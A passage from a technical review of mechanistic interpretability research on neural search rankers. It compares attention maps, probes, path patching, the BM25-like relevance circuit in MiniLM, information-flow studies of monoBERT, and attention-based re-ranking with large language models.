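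| BM25 score, layer 12 | 0.659 | 0.668 |
| Named entities, layer 4 | 0.685 | 0.705 |
| Named entities, layer 12 | 0.688 | 0.691 |
| Semantic similarity, layer 4 | 0.682 | 0.677 |
| Semantic similarity, layer 12 | 0.669 | 0.683 |

For BM25, using the layer suggested by the probe improved ranking, while using the last layer made it worse. The choice of layer may also explain why Fan and colleagues got worse rankings when they trained on keywords and ranking together, since they attached both tasks to the top of the model. For the other two properties, the probes did not clearly indicate the best layer. Most of the gains are small, and of these figures only 0.705 is a statistically significant improvement.

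The two studies also explain their gains from training on named entities in opposite ways. Fan and colleagues chose the task because fine-tuning had made entities easier to decode, so the ranker seemed to need them. Wallat and colleagues found no such increase and suggest that the extra training helped because the ranker had neglected entities. If either result can justify training on a property, probing does little to narrow down which properties to train on.

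A clear probing result also does not guarantee better ranking. Choi and colleagues tried several simple ways of using rarity in fine-tuning, including a penalty meant to keep it decodable in the upper layers. None improved the ranking, perhaps because BERT already had as much of this information as it could use.

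## What attention heads do in ranking models

A cross-encoder processes the query and the document as one text, so its attention weights link query words to document words. If "owl" in a query attends strongly to "raptors" in a passage, the ranker may have found a match that BM25 would miss. Researchers began to examine these links in 2019, soon after BERT's first successes in search. Later studies added interventions, which have produced the most detailed account so far of how a ranker works.

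### What the attention maps showed

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, studied a 24-layer BERT cross-encoder on 100 MS MARCO queries. They sorted the tokens into markers (CLS and SEP), stopwords such as "the", and regular words. The markers received the most attention, and removing them lowered MRR by 15%, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the markers helping BERT distinguish the query from the passage. Removing stopwords had no effect on MRR, even though they received as much attention as regular words. Attention weights alone would therefore have overstated the importance of stopwords.

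Qiao and colleagues removed one randomly chosen regular word at a time and recorded the change in the ranker's score. Most removals made little difference, but a few moved the score from almost 1 to almost 0. The decisive words were often in the query or close paraphrases of it. For the query "What is a macchiato coffee drink", they were "macchiato" and "coffee".

*An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking* (Zhan, Mao and colleagues, 2020) studied a 12-layer cross-encoder and also found a great deal of attention on uninformative tokens. According to the paper, BERT puts its surplus attention on tokens that occur in most documents, such as full stops, which fits the no-op account of attention sinks. The distribution of attention did not differ significantly between relevant and irrelevant passages. If attention maps look alike for both, they cannot show why the model ranks the relevant passage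 higher.

Zhan and colleagues then combined attention analysis with gradients, probes and experiments that blocked attention between the query and the passage. They concluded that query tokens gather information from the passage, while the representations of passage tokens do not depend on the query. If that is right, a search engine could process much of each passage in advance, as it does with a dual encoder.

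This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Qiao and colleagues' finding that BERT focuses on the passage words that match the query. Lu and colleagues interpret that finding as a sign that passage representations depend on the query. But the finding comes from removing words, which shows only that the ranker relies on them. The match could be encoded in the hidden state of the passage word, the query word or both.

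### Attributions instead of attention

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?*, wanted a measure of how much each token contributes to the final prediction, which attention weights within one layer do not provide. They used an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the hidden states after a chosen layer:

$$T = \mu \odot X + (1-\mu) \odot \epsilon$$

Here $X$ contains the hidden states and $\epsilon$ is random noise with a similar mean and spread. Each entry of $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the original number and 0 replaces it with noise. For each query and passage, the method searches for the $\mu$ that keeps as little information as possible while preserving the prediction. The prediction depends on the tokens whose states are kept.

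In a test of the method, deleting the 11% of tokens it rated most important lowered the predicted probability of relevance by 0.57 on average, compared with 0.27 for tokens chosen by integrated gradients and 0.14 for random tokens. Deletion makes the text unnatural, but this affects all the methods, so the comparison is still informative.

Earlier attention studies found that in BERT, other tokens attend to CLS mostly in the early layers and to SEP in later ones. Using the bottleneck, Jiang and colleagues found that the importance of CLS for their 24-layer ranker's prediction rose mainly after layer 16 and was greatest at layer 24. The two results are compatible because attention to CLS measures how much other tokens take from it, while the attribution measures how much the prediction depends on it. Someone who looked only at the attention map could easily conclude that CLS matters most in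 the early layers.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the ranker still relies on exact matches. Among the top 50 passages, the overlap between the important words in the query and in the passage decreased steadily with rank (a correlation of −0.98). That correlation uses averages over 105 queries, so individual rankings are less regular. The important tokens also tended to be near the start of the passage. When the researchers reversed the order of the sentences, MRR@10 fell from 0.40 to 0.32, though some of that drop may come from the disrupted text rather than from a preference for early information.

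### From activation patching to path patching

Researchers can find out which heads a ranker uses through activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. The two runs can use the same passage with and without an extra query word, with neutral padding in the version without it to keep the lengths equal. In 2024, Catherine Chen and colleagues did this with TAS-B, a dual encoder, and found attention heads that detect repeated words and encode how often a word occurs.

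In *MechIR*, Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned the procedure into a software toolkit and compared the two main designs on a sample of 1,000 texts. In the dual encoder, the effect of an added query word was spread over many heads, and no single head responded strongly. In the cross-encoder, several heads responded consistently, most of them in the final layers. When the added word was rare, some heads in the middle layers also responded strongly. The difference between the designs makes sense because a dual encoder processes the passage without access to the query. Parry and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

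Activation patching cannot show how a head affects the score, because the head's output may go straight to the final layer or pass through many other components first. Path patching isolates a single connection, from a sender to a receiver. For example, the original passage might be "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and the altered one might have an extra "Quebec" at the end.

1. Run the ranker on the original passage and save the output of every component.
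2. Run it on the altered passage and save the outputs again.
3. Run it on the original passage with the sender's output from step 2. Keep every other component fixed at its value from step 1, except the receiver, which is recomputed. Save the receiver's new value.
4. Run it on the original passage once more with the receiver's new value, let the later components respond, and measure the change in the score.

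A toy model with made-up numbers shows how ordinary patching and path patching differ. The sender $S$ affects the receiver $R$ directly and through a third component $M$. Here $M = 2S$, $R = S + M$, and the score equals $R$. The extra word raises $S$ from 1 to 3. With ordinary patching, $M$ rises from 2 to 6 and the score from 3 to 9. With path patching, $M$ stays at 2 and the score rises only to 5. The direct connection therefore accounts for 2 of the 6 points, and the rest goes through $M$.

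Researchers work backwards from the score. They first find the heads that affect it directly, then look for the components that feed those heads.

### A circuit that resembles BM25

Lu and colleagues used path patching to trace how a small cross-encoder detects and scores matching words. The model, MiniLM, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 33 million parameters. They number layers and heads from 0, so head 10.1 is in the second-to-last layer. They started from 10,000 query-document pairs and added either another query word, such as "Quebec", or a related word, such as "Toronto".

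Four heads in layer 10, which Lu and colleagues call relevance scoring heads, had the largest direct effect on the score. In these heads, the CLS token, from which the model computes the score, attends to words in the query. In three of them, it attends more to rarer words, as measured by inverse document frequency (IDF).

| Scoring head, from Lu and colleagues | Correlation between attention and IDF | Average IDF of the words attended to |
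|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 0.88 | 2.70 |
| 10.4 | 0.78 | 2.17 |
| 10.7 | 0.80 | 1.98 |
| 10.10 | 0.21 | 1.46 |

Together, the four heads cover the whole query, with head 10.1 attending mainly to the rarest word and head 10.10 mainly to common ones. They pass on the information that earlier layers have stored at each query word about its matches in the document.

This arrangement explains why a map of the most influential heads reveals little about a particular document. For the query "owl diet", head 10.1 would tend to highlight "owl" whether or not the passage mentions owls, because "owl" is the rarer word. The hidden state at "owl" differs between passages, but the attention weights do not show that difference.

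Heads 8.10 and 9.11 supply the scoring heads with information. In both, all the query words attend to the one or two rarest words in the query (correlations with IDF of 0.78 and 0.83). Lu and colleagues conclude that these heads copy information about the most important matches to the rest of the query, so that CLS picks it up whichever query word it attends to.

The matches come from 13 matching heads in layers 0 to 8. In these heads, a query word attends strongly to copies of itself in the document and more weakly to related words. The correlation between attention weight and similarity of meaning averages 0.50 in the matching heads and 0.13 in the others. The sum of a query word's attention to the document therefore works as a soft count of matches, in which a related word counts less than an exact match. Lu and colleagues traced the inputs of the three most important matching heads and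 found that the main direct influence came from the embeddings, which suggests that the matching starts in these heads rather than in earlier ones.

To test the matching heads, Lu and colleagues replaced their outputs with average values. The mean score of documents with an added query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4, and that of documents with an added related word fell from −2.0 to −4.6. They do not report the effect of disabling 13 other heads for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the loss of matching in particular.

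Added query words and added related words affected the score through nearly the same heads, with a correlation of 0.9996 between the heads' importance in the two cases. The effects differed in size, though. Even before the ablation, documents with an added related word scored far below those with an added query word.

### Editing the rarity of a word

The scoring heads need to know how rare each query word is. Lu and colleagues looked for this information in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

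$$W_E = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part combines a list of one number per token ($u_i$), a direction in the embedding space ($v_i$) and a strength ($\sigma_i$). Lu and colleagues call the list in the strongest part $U_0$. Its values have a correlation of −0.71 with IDF, so they tend to be higher for common words than for rare ones.

They then edited single entries in $U_0$. For the query "computer science department number", they compared the document "computer computer computer" with "science science science". Lowering the value for "computer", which should make the word seem rarer, raised the score of the first document. Raising the value had the opposite effect. The pattern held over most of the range they tested, though it reversed slightly for some edits.

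This is good evidence that the ranker uses $U_0$ to weigh words, but $U_0$ may also encode other properties of a word. A linear relation with IDF accounts for about half of the variation in $U_0$ (a correlation of −0.71), so an edit may change those other properties as well. The test documents were also unlike real text.

### When more attention goes with a lower score

BM25 limits the benefit of repeated words and makes matches count for less in long documents. Lu and colleagues tested whether the matching heads reflect both effects.

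In most of the heads, the first occurrence of a query word sharply increased the attention the word received, and further occurrences added little. This resembles term-frequency saturation in BM25.

To test the effect of document length, the researchers added as many as five irrelevant sentences to a document, taken from the results for other queries. For example, "Quebec is in Canada" might become "Quebec is in Canada. I love papaya ice-cream at Abby's." Attention from the query to the document generally increased, including attention to non-matching words, but the relevance score fell. Ranking by total attention would therefore have favored the longer document, contrary to the ranker's own scores.

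Lu and colleagues conclude that the weights mix several signals (similarity, saturation and length) and that the model separates them later. They do not show how. One possibility is that heads respond to length in different degrees. Suppose that attention in head A equals the strength of the match plus the length, and attention in head B equals the match plus three times the length. Then

$$3A - B = 3(m + l) - (m + 3l) = 2m$$

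where $m$ is the match and $l$ the length. A later layer could recover the match exactly by combining the two heads, although neither head's attention map shows it.

MacAvaney and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant sentence usually raised the scores of several other neural rankers, so not all cross-encoders show the drop in score. An explanation of how MiniLM handles length may therefore be wrong for another ranker with the same general design.

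### How well the account predicts the ranker

If the circuit captures how MiniLM computes relevance, its parts should be enough to predict the model's scores. Lu and colleagues built a linear model with three terms for each query word $q_i$:

$$\text{score} \approx c + \sum_i \Big[\, a_i\, r_i + b_i\, m_i + g_i\, r_i m_i \Big]$$

Here $r_i = -U_0(q_i)$ is the word's rarity, and $m_i$ is its soft count, a weighted sum of its attention to the document in the 13 matching heads. The product $r_i m_i$ corresponds to rarity times frequency in BM25. They fitted the coefficients to the ranker's own scores, separately for each query length, using data from 12 search datasets. For each query, the ranker and its approximation both scored BM25's top ten documents.

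| Median result, from Lu and colleagues | Linear approximation | BM25 | Random features | MiniLM itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with MiniLM's scores | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.00 | – |
| Rank correlation with MiniLM | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.00 | – |
| nDCG@10 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The correlation of 0.84 shows that rarity and soft counts contain much of the information needed to predict MiniLM's scores. But the comparison with BM25 is uneven, because the approximation has many coefficients fitted to those scores and BM25 has only two adjustable parameters. The control with random features shows that fitting alone cannot produce the result. A closer control would use attention from 13 heads outside the circuit, since many heads may contain some information about matches.

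High correlation also does not guarantee a good ranking. Suppose a ranker gives two documents for one query scores of 9 and 8, and two documents for another query scores of 1 and 0. An approximation that predicts 8 and 9 for the first pair and 0 and 1 for the second has a correlation of 0.97 with the true scores but puts both pairs in the wrong order. The actual approximation did much better, with a median rank correlation of 0.76, but agreement varied widely (mean 0.66, standard deviation 0.31).

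The approximation's rankings were clearly worse than MiniLM's. Lu and colleagues describe it as 88.4% aligned with MiniLM on nDCG@10, which is close to the ratio of the two mean scores. By that ratio, random features would reach 69%, because even a poor ordering of ten documents gets some credit. The approximation closes only about half of the gap between random features and MiniLM by median score, and about 63% by mean score.

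BM25 ranked these documents as well as MiniLM did, and slightly better on average (0.53 against 0.51). All the candidates came from BM25's own top ten, which left little to improve. The experiment therefore also could not show whether the circuit explains why cross-encoders usually outperform BM25. On passages from a 2019 search competition, for example, Vast and colleagues report an nDCG@10 of 0.74 for MiniLM and 0.51 for BM25 when MiniLM reorders 100 candidates.

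Lu and colleagues acknowledge most of the other gaps. They did not examine the feed-forward blocks, and a linear model cannot represent the ranker's nonlinear steps. MiniLM may also use knowledge from pretraining that has nothing to do with matching words. Other classical formulas combine frequency and rarity too, so the evidence is not specific to BM25. Using path patching, the researchers found parts of the ranker that matter for matching words, partly because they designed the altered documents around that kind of change. They could have missed a mechanism that judges whether a passage answers the question.

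### Three cross-encoders compared

In 2026, Vast and colleagues published a broader study of three cross-encoders: the MiniLM model that Lu and colleagues had analysed and two versions of monoBERT. They used four sets of queries related to the models' training data and six from other areas, including finance, medicine and news. Path patching would have required too much computation at this scale, and they had ruled out probing because it shows only correlations.

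The researchers divided the input into five parts (CLS, the query, the first SEP, the document and the last SEP), so each head can move information in 25 directions. They estimated the importance of each direction with integrated gradients. They also adapted Jiang and colleagues' bottleneck to switch off as many directions as possible while preserving the scores. Finally, they blocked selected directions and measured the effect on ranking.

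| Result, from Vast and colleagues | MiniLM | monoBERT-base | monoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Parameters (millions) | 33 | 110 | 340 |
| Average nDCG@10 on ten datasets | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Directions that the bottleneck kept | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| Layer after which CLS begins to separate relevant from irrelevant | 7 | about 3 | 18 |

Ranking quality barely changed when the bottleneck removed 79 to 91% of the directions. Most of what an attention map of these models shows is therefore unnecessary for ranking, at least when the rest is kept.

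The remaining directions of information flow follow a similar sequence in all three models. In the early and middle layers, information moves between the query and the document and among the words within each. In later layers, it moves mainly into the query tokens. It moves into CLS only in the last few layers, from the query in MiniLM and from both the query and the document in the monoBERT models.

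This largely settles the earlier disagreement about document tokens. They take up information from the query, contrary to what Zhan and colleagues concluded. The query tokens later collect the results, as Zhan and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues had proposed a similar two-stage explanation for MiniLM.

Experiments that block attention support this sequence. Ranking in the training domain fell to chance when Vast and colleagues blocked all attention within and between the query and the document, but stayed well above chance when they stopped document tokens from attending to one another. Cutting CLS off from the other tokens in the early layers did little harm to performance, which began to fall only when the cut extended to the last few layers.

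To see when relevance appears in CLS, the researchers applied each ranker's final scoring step to the CLS state at every layer. In MiniLM and monoBERT-large, relevant and irrelevant passages scored similarly until late in the model. In monoBERT-base, their scores differed from about layer 3. This early difference does not contradict the blocking experiment, since CLS may hold information early and still be able to collect it again later. But the scoring step was trained only on the last layer, so similar scores at earlier layers could also mean that the information is there in another form.

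Vast and colleagues checked this with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups of hidden states. In MiniLM, relevance became easier to decode from the query and document tokens as well as from CLS. In monoBERT-large, the improvement was mostly confined to CLS. They infer that MiniLM refines the evidence before sending it to CLS, while monoBERT-large does more of this refinement in CLS itself. But the method is close to a linear probe, so it shows only where relevance can be decoded.

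### What the matching heads detect

Vast and colleagues compared each head's attention between query and document words for relevant and irrelevant passages. Some heads gave much more attention to a few matching words when the passage was relevant. Zhan and colleagues had reported no significant difference in the overall distribution of attention, but differences in a few specialised heads may not show up in an overall distribution.

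Eight of MiniLM's ten most important heads by integrated gradients are among the 13 matching heads that Lu and colleagues had found by path patching. Ten heads chosen at random from the model's 144 would include about one of the 13. Because the two methods are very different, this overlap is better evidence for the matching heads than either study alone.

The two studies differ on how heads match related words. Lu and colleagues found that the same heads handle exact and related matches. Vast and colleagues report that heads matching identical words tend to be in earlier layers than heads matching different words with similar meanings, which act after the model has taken context into account. Lu and colleagues added a single word to the end of a document, where it had little context, so matches in natural passages may depend on additional heads.

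Vast and colleagues also proposed a reason why a head matches words across the two texts. Suppose the hidden state of a query word is $\bar{q} + x_i$ and that of a document word is $\bar{d} + y_j$, where $\bar{q}$ and $\bar{d}$ are common to all words of each text, and $x_i$ and $y_j$ represent their meanings. If $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, the score before the softmax is roughly

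$$\bar{q}^{\top} W \bar{d} + x_i^{\top} W y_j$$

A large first term directs the head's attention to the other text, and the second term selects words with similar meanings. Most matching heads have weights that fit this description, but some do not.

When Vast and colleagues replaced randomly chosen irrelevant passages with irrelevant ones retrieved by BM25, the difference in attention between relevant and irrelevant passages shrank. In monoBERT-large, the two heads that had responded most strongly to relevant passages no longer stood out. These heads evidently respond to shared words, and a passage can share many words with a query without answering it.

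### Evidence for or against relevance

A strong attention weight does not show whether it raises or lowers the relevance score. Several heads in MiniLM gave more attention to links between the query and the passage when the passage was irrelevant. Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM detects signs of irrelevance and treats a passage as relevant if it detects none.

They tested this on a query and an unrelated document by removing all attention except that of CLS to itself, which they varied from 0 to 1. As this attention increased, MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.73 for monoBERT-base, though the probability did not rise steadily, and only 0.14 for monoBERT-large. A version of MiniLM trained on more difficult irrelevant passages predicted "relevant" at every setting. This is consistent with a default of "relevant", but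 the test used a single pair of texts and put the models in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Vast and colleagues tried to prevent CLS in MiniLM from receiving information from any other token at any layer, yet the model kept about 80% of its ranking performance. They attribute this to setting the other tokens' weights to zero only after the softmax, which let some information through. Suppose that, before the softmax divides by the total, CLS has a value of 1 and the other tokens add up to 4 for one passage and 1 for another. The weight of CLS on itself is then 0.2 for the first passage and 0.5 for the second. Setting the other weights to zero doesn't remove this difference, so CLS still receives information about the passage through the size of its own weight.

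The idea of non-relevance signals need not conflict with the BM25-like circuit, because both can describe the same ordering. One ranker could start each document at 0 and add 4 points if it contains "owl" and 2 if it contains "diet". Another could start each document at 6 and subtract 4 points if "owl" is missing and 2 if "diet" is missing. Each document would get the same score from both rankers, so a linear approximation fitted to the scores, such as Lu and colleagues', cannot distinguish between them.

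Outside the training domain, the most important components of the monoBERT models changed considerably across datasets, while those of MiniLM changed less. The general sequence of steps stayed the same throughout. However, all three models are based on BERT, and Vast and colleagues do not claim that other encoders implement each step in the same way. The bottleneck was also harder to fit to monoBERT-large, which makes the results for that model less certain.

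In separate work, they built MICE, a cross-encoder that keeps only the exchanges the study had identified as important. They report that it is much faster and ranks better outside its training domain, which supports their description of the flow. This shows that a good ranker can work without the other exchanges, although a newly trained model may learn to use the remaining ones differently.

### Attention as a ranking signal

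Attention weights can help rank documents even when they do not explain a ranker. In 2024, Shijie Chen, Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez and Yu Su introduced in-context re-ranking, which uses an ordinary large language model without training it for search. The model receives the query and all candidate documents in one prompt. Each document's score is based on how much attention its tokens receive from the query's tokens, summed over the model's heads and layers.

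Some tokens attract attention whatever the query is, so the method runs the model a second time with a query that has no content, such as "N/A", and subtracts the result. Suppose two documents receive 0.30 and 0.25 with the real query but 0.20 and 0.05 with the empty one. Their adjusted scores are 0.10 and 0.20, so the second document moves ahead. Chen, Gutiérrez and Su found that this worked better than asking the same models to write out a ranking. A 2025 follow-up by Wuwei Zhang and colleagues also produced strong rankings using only a small set of "query-focused retrieval heads", which they selected with a few examples where the relevant text was known.

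These results indicate that attention contains some useful information about relevance. They fit the evidence from cross-encoders, where some heads respond to matches and many do not. They also show why raw attention is unreliable, since the method works by subtracting attention unrelated to the query or choosing suitable heads.

When a method defines its ranking score as a sum of attention weights, those weights explain the ranking exactly. But the language model may not rely on the same weights when it writes an answer. Choosing heads with labelled examples resembles training a probe in that it shows relevance can be decoded from the heads' attention. To find out whether the model uses those heads, researchers would have to change the heads' output and see whether the answer changes.
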